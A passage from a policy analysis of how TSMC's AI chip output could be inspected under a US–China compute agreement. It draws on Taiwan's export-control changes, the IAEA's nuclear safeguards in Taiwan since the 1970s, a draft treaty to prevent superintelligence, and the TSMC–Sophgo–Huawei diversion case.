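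Taiwan already follows arms-control rules that it had no part in making. 三立新聞網's *鍾佳濱痛斥台灣晶片出口中國未管制 龔明鑫說明！* (2026) reports that economy minister Kung Ming-hsin told legislators in June 2026 that Taiwan's export controls follow the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which some 40 states coordinate their controls on arms and dual-use goods. Taiwan is not a member. It also accepts international inspections of its nuclear material. This compliance has helped Taipei present itself as a responsible government, and chip inspections would give it another opportunity to do so.

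Good relations with Washington are probably a stronger motive than either of these. Taiwan depends on American arms, and its exporters depend on American customers and are exposed to American tariffs. A president who wanted an agreement with Xi could therefore do Taiwan serious harm if it refused. Taipei might then do better to consent early and ask for something in return, such as a promise that PRC nationals would never enter the fabs, or a say in what Washington told Beijing.

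### Making chip smuggling a crime

Taipei's recent work on export controls is the best available evidence of how far it will change its law to suit Washington. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Taiwan had no equivalent offence, even though its companies make and assemble most of the hardware. Its controls on exports to China covered only 12 types of chipmaking equipment and not the chips themselves, according to the public broadcaster's report *立院公聽會討論修貿易法 防堵高階晶片輸出中國* (許, 2026). Other restricted destinations face a list of more than 10,000 items, a DPP legislator complained in 中央社's *立委籲修法加嚴晶片輸中 龔明鑫：將重新盤點清單* (2026).

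Taiwan first restricted exports to individual companies. In June 2025 it blacklisted Huawei and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, so Taiwanese firms needed permission to supply them. Sales to other Chinese buyers remained legal in Taiwan. Prosecutors in Keelung therefore had to rely on allegations of forged documents when they detained three people in May 2026 over about 50 servers containing Nvidia chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan weighs criminal ban on AI chip exports to all of China*. By November the prosecutors had indicted eight people over the diversion of AI servers made by the American company Supermicro.

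In October Kung said that Taiwan would add AI servers and advanced chips to its control list to meet commitments in its 2026 trade agreement with the United States, but gave no starting date. Smugglers would then face up to five years in prison under the existing Foreign Trade Act, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*. *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* (Chuang, 2026) reported that the ministry also planned to align Taiwan's rules with the US Foreign Direct Product Rule. Washington uses that rule to control goods made abroad with American technology.

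DPP legislators want to go further, with a bill that would write the controls into a new Article 13-2 of the Foreign Trade Act and cover shipments through third countries. It would raise the maximum sentence to ten years, with fines of NT$5 million to NT$10 million, according to *台灣討論擴大先進半導體對中國大陸出口管制* (2026), a report by the Russian state media outlet 俄羅斯衛星通訊社 that drew on Taiwanese newspapers. 許 reported that Lin Chin-fu, a law professor, argued at a legislative hearing on 2 November that the ministry could achieve much the same by expanding its list under the existing act. If he is right, the government could tighten the controls without the opposition's votes.

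It had still not acted by early December. On 6 December the economy ministry said it was "reviewing supporting measures" to expand the controls but gave no details, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Taiwan reviews chip export controls after Nvidia scandal*. Kung had told legislators six months earlier that his ministry had begun work on the law. One person familiar with the talks said in June that Taiwan had agreed to follow the American approach "directionally" but had not decided how closely, the Taipei Times reported.

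Taipei is thus willing to change its law for Washington, but slowly and after bargaining over tariffs. These changes would keep chips from China, whereas an inspection agreement would give China information about chips, so the changes are better evidence that Taipei would admit American inspectors than that it would let the results go to Beijing. The new controls could still help with a count. If they required a permit for every shipment of AI servers, whatever its destination, Taipei would have export records to compare with TSMC's production.

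### What TSMC could agree to by itself

TSMC can consent to some inspections without a treaty, as companies routinely admit outsiders under contract. Its financial auditors already have to check its inventory. European certification bodies have approved TSMC sites that make smartcard chips, after evaluators visited to check physical security and the handling of sensitive material. A similar contract for AI chips could give a private firm the right to compare wafer starts, test results, scrap and shipments. American or third-country auditors could enter Taiwan on ordinary business terms, as long as the government did not object.

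TSMC's customers would be harder to satisfy. They own the designs that TSMC manufactures, and each has reason to hide its order volumes from the others. A few customers buy most of TSMC's AI processors, so their written consent would let auditors count most of those chips. But auditors would also need to confirm that lines supposedly making phone chips were not making AI chips, which would expose business information about Apple, Qualcomm and others that have no stake in a compute agreement.

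TSMC faced a smaller version of this problem in 2021, when the US Commerce Department asked chipmakers for information on inventories, orders and production during a global shortage. TSMC replied by the November deadline but said it had disclosed no data specific to any customer. It would probably prefer to withhold such data again and report only totals for each class of chip, checked by an auditor who would see the customers' names but not report them.

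Shareholders would look at the commercial risk. Foreign investors own most of TSMC's shares, and its directors have a legal duty to act in the company's interests. An audit could interrupt production, leak secrets or lead to a cap on sales. Refusing one could anger the American government, whose export rules already decide which customers TSMC may serve. The directors could reasonably conclude that an audit would harm the company less than refusing, especially if customers asked for it and someone else paid for it.

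A contract could not bring in PRC officials, because Taipei would still control their entry and TSMC would need its permission to cooperate with them. TSMC would also need permission to report directly to Beijing. Taipei would have less control over figures that an American auditor had lawfully taken home, so if it wanted a say in whether Washington shared them, it would have to demand one before the auditor arrived.

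## International inspectors on the nuclear model

Taiwan is not a member of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but it already admits the agency's inspectors, who check that nuclear material there stays in civilian use. A draft AI treaty published in November 2025 suggests copying this arrangement for chips.

### A treaty that Taiwan would follow without signing

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit whose researchers think that AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction. Its draft agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Any cluster more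 powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors would have to be in a declared and monitored facility, and the coalition would track every new AI chip from the fab to such a facility. Scher and colleagues concede that governments lacked the will to adopt the agreement in 2025.

A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work, including monitoring chip production. An Executive Council, whose only members at first would be the United States and the PRC, would oversee it. The council would appoint the technical body's director-general, set its budget and approve challenge inspections, which inspectors make when they suspect a breach. The council could make new decisions only by consensus, and either member could veto any decision by the technical body.

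Monitoring would cover processor and memory production, testing, packaging and server assembly. A plant that the coalition could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Only two or three plants run the TSMC process behind most AI chips, according to an estimate in the notes to a companion treaty text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Newer chips use later processes, so the plants will change, but their number should stay small.

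Scher and colleagues discuss Taiwan in two brief passages. They would encourage Taipei to declare itself bound by the agreement's principles without signing it, and to accept routine and challenge inspections. The practical terms could be modeled on the agreement among Taiwan, the United States and the IAEA.

Other parts of the draft conflict with this plan. Article I allows only parties to own AI chips, or the means of making them, where these could lead to superintelligence without supervision. According to the companion notes, parties could not sell chips or chipmaking equipment to non-parties, which would give states a reason to join. Taiwan would not be a party, so these rules, read literally, would forbid ASML to sell TSMC more lithography machines unless the agreement explicitly exempted Taiwan.

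Article IV would also cause trouble because it requires inspectors representing the United States and the PRC to approve medium-sized training runs in person, which in Taiwan would put Chinese officials inside local data centres. The enforcement rules might alarm Taipei more. Parties could go beyond sanctions to disrupt dangerous AI work, and Article I commits the other parties at least not to impede "reasonable measures" against such work in non-party territory. Beijing could accuse Taiwan of a breach and then argue that Washington had promised not to interfere.

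On 27 January 1970 the ROC ratified the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), under which most states renounce nuclear weapons and accept IAEA inspections. Scher and colleagues also say that Taiwan never signed the treaty, but the IAEA's *Report of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1972) still listed the ROC among its parties. When Taipei later said that it considers itself bound by the NPT, it was continuing a promise it had made when most of the world treated it as a state. Taipei would have no earlier signature to refer to with a chip treaty.

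### What the nuclear agreement provides

The parties to the three-way agreement are the IAEA and the governments of the ROC and the United States. Specialists call it INFCIRC/158, after its IAEA document number. *The Text of a Safeguards Transfer Agreement Relating to a Bilateral Agreement* (IAEA, 1972) reproduces it in full.

The agreement builds on a supply relationship. In 1955 Washington agreed to provide the ROC with civilian nuclear technology, on condition that the ROC used it only for peaceful purposes and accepted American checks. INFCIRC/158 transfers the checking to the IAEA, which keeps an inventory of what it has to safeguard. The inventory includes:

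- equipment, facilities and nuclear material that came from the United States;
- other nuclear material that passes through that equipment;
- plutonium and other fissile material produced with any of these, from the moment of production.

Neither government may use anything on its inventory for a military purpose. They normally report a transfer within two weeks of arrival. If they dispute the IAEA's calculation of how much fissile material a plant has produced, the IAEA's figure stands until they reach agreement. *The Text of a Safeguards Agreement* (IAEA, 1969) announced a separate agreement between the IAEA and the ROC, which covers a research reactor that Canada supplied.

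INFCIRC/158 suspends Washington's inspection rights over an item while it is on the inventory. If the IAEA can no longer verify the item, it comes off the inventory and the American rights resume. The agency may then give Washington information to help it use them. Under the text, Washington has a right to inspect but no duty to do so, although writers sometimes describe this as an American obligation to take over.

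The ROC also promises IAEA inspectors the agency's usual privileges and immunities. Any party can leave on six months' notice, although the agreement continues to apply to fissile material already produced until the agency ends its safeguards on it. Under the IAEA's standard rules on inspectors, which the agreement largely adopts, the agency proposes inspectors by name and a government can object. A similar rule for chip inspections would let Taipei turn away PRC nationals without a text that explicitly excludes them.

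Several of these provisions would suit a chip agreement. TSMC depends on American equipment and design software, so Washington could make inspection a condition of supplying them and then transfer the inspections to an international body. Every AI chip made with that equipment would enter the inventory automatically, as plutonium does. The rule on disputed calculations would help with disputes over yields, since TSMC knows far more than any inspector about how many working chips a wafer should produce.

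### Sorting out the dates

Published accounts give different dates for the arrangement, mainly because there were two three-way agreements and the later one took more than a year to approve, sign and publish.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 July 1955 | The United States and the ROC sign their agreement on civilian nuclear cooperation |
| 21 September 1964 | They sign a first three-way agreement with the IAEA |
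| 13 October 1969 | The agreement on the Canadian reactor enters into force |
| 23 February 1971 | The IAEA's Board of Governors approves the request for a new three-way agreement |
| 25 October 1971 | The UN General Assembly gives China's seat to the PRC |
| 6 December 1971 | The three parties sign INFCIRC/158, which takes effect at once and replaces the 1964 agreement |
| 9 December 1971 | The IAEA's Board adopts its own resolution on who represents China |
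| 8 March 1972 | The IAEA publishes INFCIRC/158 |
| 1984 | The PRC joins the IAEA |
| 1998 | Taiwan accepts additional inspection measures |

*IAEA*, a page on the website of Taiwan's Nuclear Safety Commission, says that Taiwan signed INFCIRC/158 in 1964, but that is the date of the agreement INFCIRC/158 replaced. The commission dates the additional measures to 1998. Some accounts give 1988, which must be wrong because the measures come from a model protocol that the IAEA's Board approved only in 1997, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*.

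The reactor agreement and the Board's approval of INFCIRC/158 predate Taipei's loss of the UN seat, but the parties signed INFCIRC/158 six weeks after the General Assembly's vote and three days before the agency's own resolution. The common claim that the agreements predate the loss of the seat is therefore only partly true. The timing of the signing looks deliberate, though this is an inference.

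### How the inspections survived 1972

Telegrams from Romania's embassy in Vienna, where the IAEA has its headquarters, describe what followed, much of it at second hand. Romania was not neutral, since it had proposed the Board's resolution and wanted to help Beijing take its place in the agency.

After the resolution, the IAEA began to wind up the technical aid and research support that Taipei had received as a member. Taipei still had to accept inspections, and the agency's annual report listed both safeguards agreements as in force on 30 June 1972.

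The agency's lawyers held that agreements signed before the resolution remained valid unless the Board decided otherwise, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Telegram from the Romanian Embassy in Vienna to Director Virgil Constantinescu* (15 March 1972). The Romanians believed that the Secretariat had published INFCIRC/158 under American pressure and had waited until after the Board's 29 February meeting to keep the governors from discussing it. If nobody objected to the published text, the Secretariat would conclude that inspections could continue.

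By April the IAEA was planning a visit for May or June. The United States and Canada supported it, as did the agency's inspector general and its Japanese legal director, who argued that Japan's security was at stake. Aninoiu (1972) reported in *Telegram from the Romanian Embassy in Vienna to Director Virgil Constantinescu* that the agency was prepared to inspect "in a tacit manner" while telling Beijing every detail. The director general, Sigvard Eklund, wanted to travel to Beijing to discuss it.

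The visit was delayed until the autumn. In September Eklund said the Secretariat would feel obliged to inspect unless the Board or the agency's General Conference cancelled the agreements, according to Popescu (1972), in *Telegram from the Romanian Embassy in Vienna to Ion Voicu*. Neither body cancelled them. An American inspector was due to arrive on 23 October for three days, mainly because Canada wanted a check on the reactor it was supplying, according to Aninoiu (1972), in *Telegram from the Romanian Embassy in Vienna to Deputy Minister Nicolae Ecobescu*. A Canadian diplomat said his government would explain to Beijing why inspections also served China's security.

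The inspector found "nothing worrying", according to a telegram of 29 November in the Wilson Center Digital Archive. However, agency officials feared that within two or three years the reactor could produce 10 to 15 kilograms of plutonium annually, and they expected to return in 1973. They were unsure what Beijing wanted. China's ambassador had earlier demanded an end to all contact with Taipei, but a later Chinese speech at the UN suggested that Beijing was content to stay out of the agency for the time being. The Romanian embassy considered the inspection a violation of the December resolution, but advised against raising the matter at the Board because Beijing had not asked for this and stopping the inspections would probably not persuade it to join.

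Beijing's answer reached the embassy the next day. Aninoiu reported that, according to a Chinese diplomat in Vienna, Canada had sought Beijing's tacit approval for further inspections, and Beijing had rejected both the inspections and any future contact between the IAEA and Taiwan. The inspections continued anyway. Beijing was not a member of the agency and had no vote there, and no Board member forced a decision on its behalf.

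### What "non-governmental" means

The IAEA still describes its dealings with Taiwan in language that suits Beijing. Its *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024) lists the states that have accepted the stronger inspection measures and mentions Taiwan only in a footnote, which describes relations with "the authorities in Taiwan, China" as "non-governmental" under a decision by the Board. Its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) likewise counts 191 states with safeguards agreements and adds "And Taiwan, China" in a footnote.

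The formula has not made the inspections weak. According to Taiwan's Nuclear Safety Commission, they include unannounced visits, and since 1995 the commission has kept a nuclear expert at Taipei's office in Austria to work with the IAEA. Taipei accepted the additional measures in 1998 through an exchange of letters between the commission, which is a regulator, and the IAEA, so nobody had to sign a treaty on behalf of a government.

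Habit could explain why Beijing tolerated the older agreements, but the IAEA gained new powers in Taiwan in 1998, when the PRC had been a member for 14 years. This is the best evidence that Beijing can accept international inspections there when their name and form suit it. It still watches the matter closely. After a meeting with the IAEA's director general in 2023, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported that he said he took China's concerns about Taiwan seriously.

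The arrangement uses the name "Taiwan, China", which Taipei rejects in other organisations. Taipei has put up with it because its nuclear power industry needed foreign fuel and equipment.

### Whether inspection stopped a Taiwanese bomb

Taiwan is a useful test of inspection because it had a secret weapons programme while the inspectors were visiting. Declassified documents in Burr (2007), *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s*, show that American intelligence concluded in November 1972, weeks after the October inspection, that Taipei intended to develop the ability to make and test a nuclear device. The Canadian reactor was the same model as the one that produced the plutonium for India's first nuclear test in 1974. To use the reactor's plutonium in a weapon, Taiwan would first have had to separate it from the spent fuel, a step called reprocessing.

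In the summer of 1976, the IAEA's inspector general made discoveries at the reactor and related sites that raised fears of secret reprocessing. The United States also had evidence that Taiwan was trying to buy reprocessing technology abroad. When the American ambassador demanded that this stop, Taipei promised to end all reprocessing activity. Premier Chiang Ching-kuo offered to have American scientists live in Taiwan at his government's expense and work anywhere in the nuclear programme. The ambassador hesitated, partly because the arrangement might suggest that Washington was dissatisfied with the IAEA's inspectors.

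The inspectors had missed an exit port at the reactor's fuel pond, which safeguards did not cover. Early in 1977 a person whose name the State Department has withheld, probably an IAEA inspector, told an American official about it. Someone could have removed spent fuel through the port unseen, although investigators had found no sign that anyone had. The Carter administration then demanded that Taiwan suspend the reactor, send its plutonium to the United States and give up work on enrichment, reprocessing and heavy water. By May, Taipei had closed a laboratory that could separate small amounts of plutonium and had shut down the reactor, telling most of the staff that the shutdown was routine maintenance.

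The reactor restarted in 1978 under tighter conditions. That summer an American team found signs of a secret uranium enrichment project at a military research institute whose director had not wanted the team to visit. Chiang complained that Washington treated his country in a way "few other countries would tolerate", then gave a written assurance that the country would not develop nuclear weapons. American teams continued to visit after Washington ended official relations in January 1979. An American memorandum from December 1978 describes a planned confidential assurance that Taiwan considered itself bound by the NPT. The declaration that Scher and colleagues take as their model therefore came at least partly from a request Washington made in negotiations over nuclear supplies.

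These measures did not end the programme. In January 1988 Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear research institute, left for the United States. He had been a CIA informant (Cheung, *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons*). Taiwan had been building a secret plant that could have extracted plutonium from spent fuel, and stopped work on it under American pressure, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988). American officials had the facility dismantled and the research reactor shut. Burr notes that Taiwan had not yet separated any plutonium there.

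The IAEA's access produced valuable clues in 1976 and 1977, but they led to results only because of American intelligence and Taiwan's dependence on American protection. In 1988 the decisive information came from a spy. The task of inspectors at TSMC would be easier in one respect, because they would measure production at known plants instead of searching for a hidden one. But a loading bay that their cameras did not cover would undermine a chip count as much as the exit port undermined safeguards at the reactor.

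### How the chip case differs

In the nuclear case, Washington wanted the inspectors to find any violation, because a Taiwanese bomb would have wrecked its new relationship with Beijing. It then used its influence over Taipei to correct the violations they found. Under a chip agreement, the most likely reason to understate TSMC's output would be to hide processors bound for American companies or agencies. Washington might then have something to hide, and Beijing could not count on it to press Taipei. The fallback in INFCIRC/158, which returns inspection to the Americans if the international inspectors leave, would also lose much of its value to Beijing.

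Beijing's interests differ less between the two cases. Nuclear inspections helped to keep a weapon out of Taipei's hands, and Beijing would also gain from a count at TSMC. But it might still object, because in 1972 it rejected inspections that plainly benefited it. It was then working hard for recognition as the government of China, and it put the principle that Taipei should have no official contacts ahead of a gain in security. Its claim to represent China is now secure almost everywhere, so it may be able to be more flexible.

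The largest difference is who would have to act. In 1972 inspections continued unless the Board voted to end them, and Beijing had no seat on it. Under the rules Scher and colleagues propose, the technical body could not make an arrangement with Taipei if Beijing objected, or carry out a challenge inspection at TSMC without Beijing's agreement. Canada asked Beijing only not to object to inspections already under way, and Beijing refused. As a founding member of a chip body, Beijing would have to approve inspections in advance.

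The United States would have the same veto and could block a challenge inspection that might embarrass an American company. Either government could also use its veto to extract concessions on other subjects. Taipei would have no vote, although it could still refuse to let the inspectors in.

Negotiators could reduce the problem by putting the inspection plan for Taiwan in an annex to the treaty. Beijing and Washington would consent once, when they ratified the treaty, and the text could specify that later routine inspections needed no further decision. Inspections would then continue by default, as the IAEA's did in 1972, when anyone who wanted to stop them had to win a vote. Challenge inspections would be harder to exempt from further decisions, since both governments would want control over surprise visits at home.

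Beijing would still have to accept an annex about Taiwan, and Taipei would have to accept an inspectorate in which Beijing held half the votes and a veto. The inspectorate would probably not count as a PRC body under the Cross-Strait Act or the National Security Act, but Taipei would want that settled before TSMC opened its records.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention as a warning

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) is a closer match for a new chip inspection body than the IAEA, because the PRC was a member from the start. Beijing signed the Chemical Weapons Convention when it opened for signature in 1993 and was a member when it took effect in 1997. NTI, an American research group on weapons of mass destruction, notes in its summary of Taiwan's treaty commitments that Taiwan cannot join. To join, a state must ratify the convention and deposit its ratification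 with the UN secretary-general, and the UN does not treat Taiwan as a state.

Taipei has said that it complies with the Chemical Weapons Convention even though Taiwan is not a party to it. However, the OPCW carries out its routine inspections in member states, and no inspection in Taiwan is publicly known. Taiwan had no earlier agreement with the organisation that could be treated as still valid, and no arrangement like INFCIRC/158 has taken the place of membership.

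Taiwan also faces the penalties meant for states that choose not to join. Since 2000, the convention has barred members from trading certain chemicals with non-members, and it requires assurances about the final use of others. The draft AI treaty similarly bans selling chips and equipment to non-parties. If its negotiators forgot to exempt Taiwan, they would repeat the chemical convention's mistake in an industry where Taiwan matters much more.

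That importance is also the main reason to expect a different outcome. The world could control chemical weapons reasonably well without inspecting Taiwan's chemical plants, so OPCW members had little reason to quarrel with Beijing over inspections there. A chip count would have to include TSMC, so Washington and Beijing would have to solve the problem before the treaty took effect.

### Inspectors from a third state

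Washington and Beijing could instead ask another country to do the counting. It would need chipmaking expertise and working relations with Beijing, Washington and Taipei. The Netherlands and Japan have the expertise, but both restrict exports of chipmaking equipment to China in support of American policy, so Beijing would probably object to them. Singapore might be easier to agree on. It has its own chip industry, and the presidents of the PRC and Taiwan met there in 2015.

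Using inspectors from a third state would still raise the question of Taiwan's status. Beijing's objection to official interactions with Taipei would apply, for example, to a team of Singaporean civil servants in Hsinchu. Singapore would also need Taipei's permission, probably through an agreement between their unofficial offices. Beijing could waive its objection for inspections, but it would then be approving contact of a kind it condemns elsewhere.

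Inspectors who owe their places to rival governments can end up continuing the dispute, even on a panel from several countries, which might look more balanced. The armistice that halted the Korean War in 1953 set up a commission of Swedes, Swiss, Poles and Czechoslovaks, two nationalities chosen by each side, to check that neither side was bringing in reinforcements. The American-led command ended the inspections in the South in 1956, complaining that the communist members had obstructed those in the North. A chip inspectorate would do better to hire people whom both governments accept individually.

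### A private firm

A private firm would raise the fewest questions about sovereignty. It could work under the kind of contract TSMC can already sign by itself, and its staff would not represent a state. Taipei could allow the inspections without signing anything with Beijing, and Beijing could receive the firm's report without acknowledging Taipei's authority.

The UN used companies in this way in its oil-for-food programme in Iraq, where Lloyd's Register, a British firm, and later Cotecna, a Swiss one, checked goods as they crossed the border. The programme also shows the risk of conflicts of interest. The son of the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, had worked for Cotecna, and a later inquiry faulted Annan for failing to have the possible conflict properly investigated.

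Any firm large enough to audit TSMC would probably have clients in both the United States and mainland China. Either government could threaten that business if it disliked a finding, and the chip count would matter much more to both governments than the audit fee. The two governments could each pay half the fee several years in advance and agree that neither could dismiss the firm alone. They could also appoint two firms to work from the same records, so that if one changed its figures under pressure, they would differ from the other's.

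A contract also gives an auditor less power than a treaty gives an inspector. If TSMC refused to show a record, the auditor could report the refusal or resign, but could not compel the company to cooperate. Taipei could partly address this by making cooperation a condition of TSMC's export permits. The requirement would rest on Taiwan's own law, so Beijing would not have to sign anything recognising it.

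The private and international models could be combined. The technical body in the draft treaty could set the method and hire the firm, while the firm made its own contract with TSMC and dealt with Taiwanese regulators. The body would then have no official relations with Taipei, and its reports could list production by plant without naming the country each plant was in. Beijing could still veto the choice of firm, so the count could begin only if Beijing wanted it enough to approve one.

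## American monitoring with results shared with Beijing

Under US-only monitoring, Beijing would not get the vote on who enters TSMC's fabs that an international inspectorate would give it. No PRC official would enter Taiwan, and Taipei would deal only with the United States, its main arms supplier. Washington also has more influence over TSMC than any other foreign government. However, Beijing would have to rely on the US government's figures, even though US companies buy most of the chips.

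### The steps from the fab to Beijing

No government has published a plan for such an arrangement, but existing practice suggests how one might work:

1. AIT and TECRO, the two unofficial missions, sign an agreement on which plants Americans may enter, which records they may see and what Washington may pass on.
2. Taipei authorises TSMC to cooperate, so that employees who open protected records do not break the National Security Act.
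3. American monitors follow wafers through production, testing and packaging, in person or through a data feed.
4. They put the results into a report whose format Washington and Beijing have already settled.
5. Taipei checks that the report contains only what it agreed to release.
6. Washington sends the report to Beijing and answers its questions, going back to the monitors where necessary.

Agreements between AIT and TECRO have full force in American law under sections 6 and 10(a) of the Taiwan Relations Act, according to the Office of the Federal Register's *Agreements in Force as of December 31, 2011* (2012). Section 12 requires the State Department to send them to Congress. If the president decides that publication would harm national security, the department sends the text in confidence to only the foreign affairs committees of the two houses. A confidential agreement would give Beijing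 less to protest about in public, although it might well leak.

The same list contains several precedents. In August 2004 the two offices agreed to post AIT representatives at the port of Kaohsiung and TECRO representatives at certain American seaports. This was part of a US counterterrorism programme in which American customs officers identify suspicious containers and local officials examine them. A 1993 agreement helped American agricultural officials inspect Taiwanese fruit and vegetables. Others cover mutual assistance between customs services, the protection of sensitive information, and the immunities of the two offices' staff. Taipei has therefore accepted American officials at sensitive sites before, but none of these agreements let them into a private company's factory to report on it to Beijing.

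A data feed would intrude less than resident monitors. TSMC's factory software already records the movement of every wafer carrier and could send daily totals to an American office. But the feed would contain only what TSMC had entered, so monitors would still have to visit and check the records in both directions, as auditors do with a warehouse. They would trace carriers from the records to the shelves to catch entries for stock that does not exist, and from the shelves to the records to catch undeclared production, which is the greater danger in a chip count.

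Americans have monitored for two rival governments before. Under the 1975 agreement between Egypt and Israel on the Sinai, American civilians staffed watch stations near two mountain passes and reported troop movements to both governments. Unlike those monitors, who watched other countries' armies, American inspectors at TSMC would be counting chips made for American companies.

### American law inside a Taiwanese company

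Washington's legal power over TSMC comes from the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which covers TSMC's advanced chips because they are made with American equipment and software. The Global Taiwan Institute cites an expert who compared this to American technology "contaminating" whatever it touches. In May 2020 Washington tightened the rule against Huawei, which then accounted for about 14% of TSMC's revenue. TSMC immediately stopped taking Huawei's orders and made its last shipments to the company that September.

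The rule lets Washington forbid exports, attach conditions to them and demand records, but it doesn't give American officials the right to enter a building in Hsinchu. If TSMC refused them entry, Washington could cut off equipment or block sales, but that would also cut off the chips that American companies need. The threat is more useful for getting documents than regular access to a fab.

### How TSMC's chips reached Huawei

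The Huawei ban also provides the best evidence of how American oversight can fail. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, found a die made by TSMC inside one of Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processors. Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, had ordered the dies as its own products. It denied doing any business with Huawei.

The House Select Committee on China (2026) wrote to the Commerce Department that TSMC had made about $500 million worth of wafers for Sophgo and that Huawei had obtained millions of dies in 2023 and 2024. In March 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, put the number of dies at more than two million. Huawei's later Ascend 910C uses two such dies, so two million would be enough for a million of those processors, before any losses in packaging. By August 2026 TSMC faced a possible penalty of $1 billion.

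TSMC must have known how many wafers it had made for Sophgo, but it did not know what the dies were for or where they would end up. It had relied on the customer's description, and the customer could send unpackaged dies elsewhere to be joined with memory. American monitors who counted only the chips that customers declared as AI processors would have missed these dies too. To catch them, monitors would have to count every large advanced die, whatever the customer called it, and track it at least as far as packaging.

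Washington had a strong reason to catch this diversion, since it supplied China's leading AI company contrary to American export policy. Yet American officials learned of the dies from a private laboratory that took apart a finished product. American monitors inside TSMC would have better information than those officials had in 2023, but they could still miss a diversion if they relied on a customer's paperwork.

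### The foundry rule and its present status

The Commerce Department's response was the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), usually known as the foundry due-diligence rule. The bureau is the department's export-control agency. Under the rule, a fab must presume that any logic chip it makes with a process of 16/14 nanometres or finer is a restricted AI processor. It then needs a licence to export the chip unless one of these conditions applies:

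- The designer is on an approved list, or has a temporary "authorised" status.
- The fab itself packages the chip outside China and other restricted countries, and attests that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company on an approved list gives the same assurance.

For products without high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI processors use, the transistor limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

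In a count, American monitors could use the bureau's method for estimating transistors to sort the dies into broad classes while leaving the designs confidential. The bureau multiplies the area of a die by the number of transistors that the process can fit into a square millimetre. A die of 600 square millimetres on a process that fits 100 million per square millimetre would count as having 60 billion. TSMC knows both the area and the density without opening the customer's design file, which its contracts may forbid it to analyse. Some laptop processors also exceed 30 billion transistors, so the monitors would have to check at the packaging plant which dies were joined to high-bandwidth memory.

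The rule also requires fabs to report to the bureau every quarter on chips for authorised designers, giving the designer, product name, model number if known, and quantity sold. Washington thus has a legal means of collecting production data from TSMC. But the requirement does not cover approved designers, and the original list of 33 includes Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet, Amazon and Broadcom. The reports therefore leave out most of the AI processors that a compute agreement would need to count. The bureau reserved the power to impose reporting on approved designers that raise national security or foreign policy concerns. It could in principle use that power to collect the missing data, but it would have to explain why a treaty with China was such a concern.

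For a time it was unclear whether the foundry rule still applied. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era scheme for licensing AI chips worldwide. The foundry rule relied on a worldwide licence requirement introduced by that scheme. In August 2026 the House Select Committee on China warned that fabs might conclude they no longer had to comply with the foundry rule, although it believed TSMC and others had complied throughout.

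The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), filed on 16 November, formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule but keeps the foundry presumption and makes it harder to overcome. The Foreign Direct Product Rule still applies worldwide to advanced chips, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The changes took effect on 19 November and affect designers that are neither approved nor authorised, depending on where they or their parent companies are based. 이 (2026), a reporter for a Korean trade newspaper, wrote in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that the bureau had sharply cut back the approved-packager route to stop Chinese companies obtaining chips through shell companies in third countries.

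These changes make another case like Sophgo's less likely, but they do little to help count the chips made for large American customers, which can still use the approved-designer route. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. Treasury Secretary Bessent also speaks for Washington on its AI talks with Beijing, so the officials who control TSMC's export rules are close to those who would negotiate a compute agreement. That might make it easier to combine the export rules with the agreement, but it might also tempt officials to treat data from TSMC as something to trade.

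### What TSMC disclosed in 2021

Washington once asked TSMC for data similar to what monitors would need. In a September 2021 questionnaire on the chip shortage, the Commerce Department asked chipmakers about their products, inventories, order backlogs and production times. It also asked for the three largest customers for each leading product and each customer's share of that product's sales. Answering was voluntary, but Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that she had other tools if companies did not cooperate.

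TSMC sent a public form and confidential attachments, and said it had kept customer-specific data out of its answer. More than 150 companies and other organisations replied. In January 2022 the department published combined results, but not individual companies' confidential answers. According to these results, the median stock held by chip users fell from 40 days' supply in 2019 to fewer than five in 2021.

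The 2021 episode suggests that TSMC will give Washington a lot of information under pressure, but will resist naming its customers. Disclosure would be more sensitive under a compute agreement, because the information would ultimately go to Beijing. The agreement would also need accurate figures about every quarter, whereas nobody visited TSMC's factories to check its 2021 answers.

American customers could supply some of the information TSMC withheld. The Commerce Department has used the Defense Production Act to compel American companies to answer surveys, as it did in 2024 to find out how much they relied on older Chinese chips. Monitors could compare Nvidia's record of deliveries with TSMC's record of shipments and investigate any differences. The comparison would be weaker if Nvidia and TSMC had agreed to hide the same chips.

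### The trade agreements of 2026

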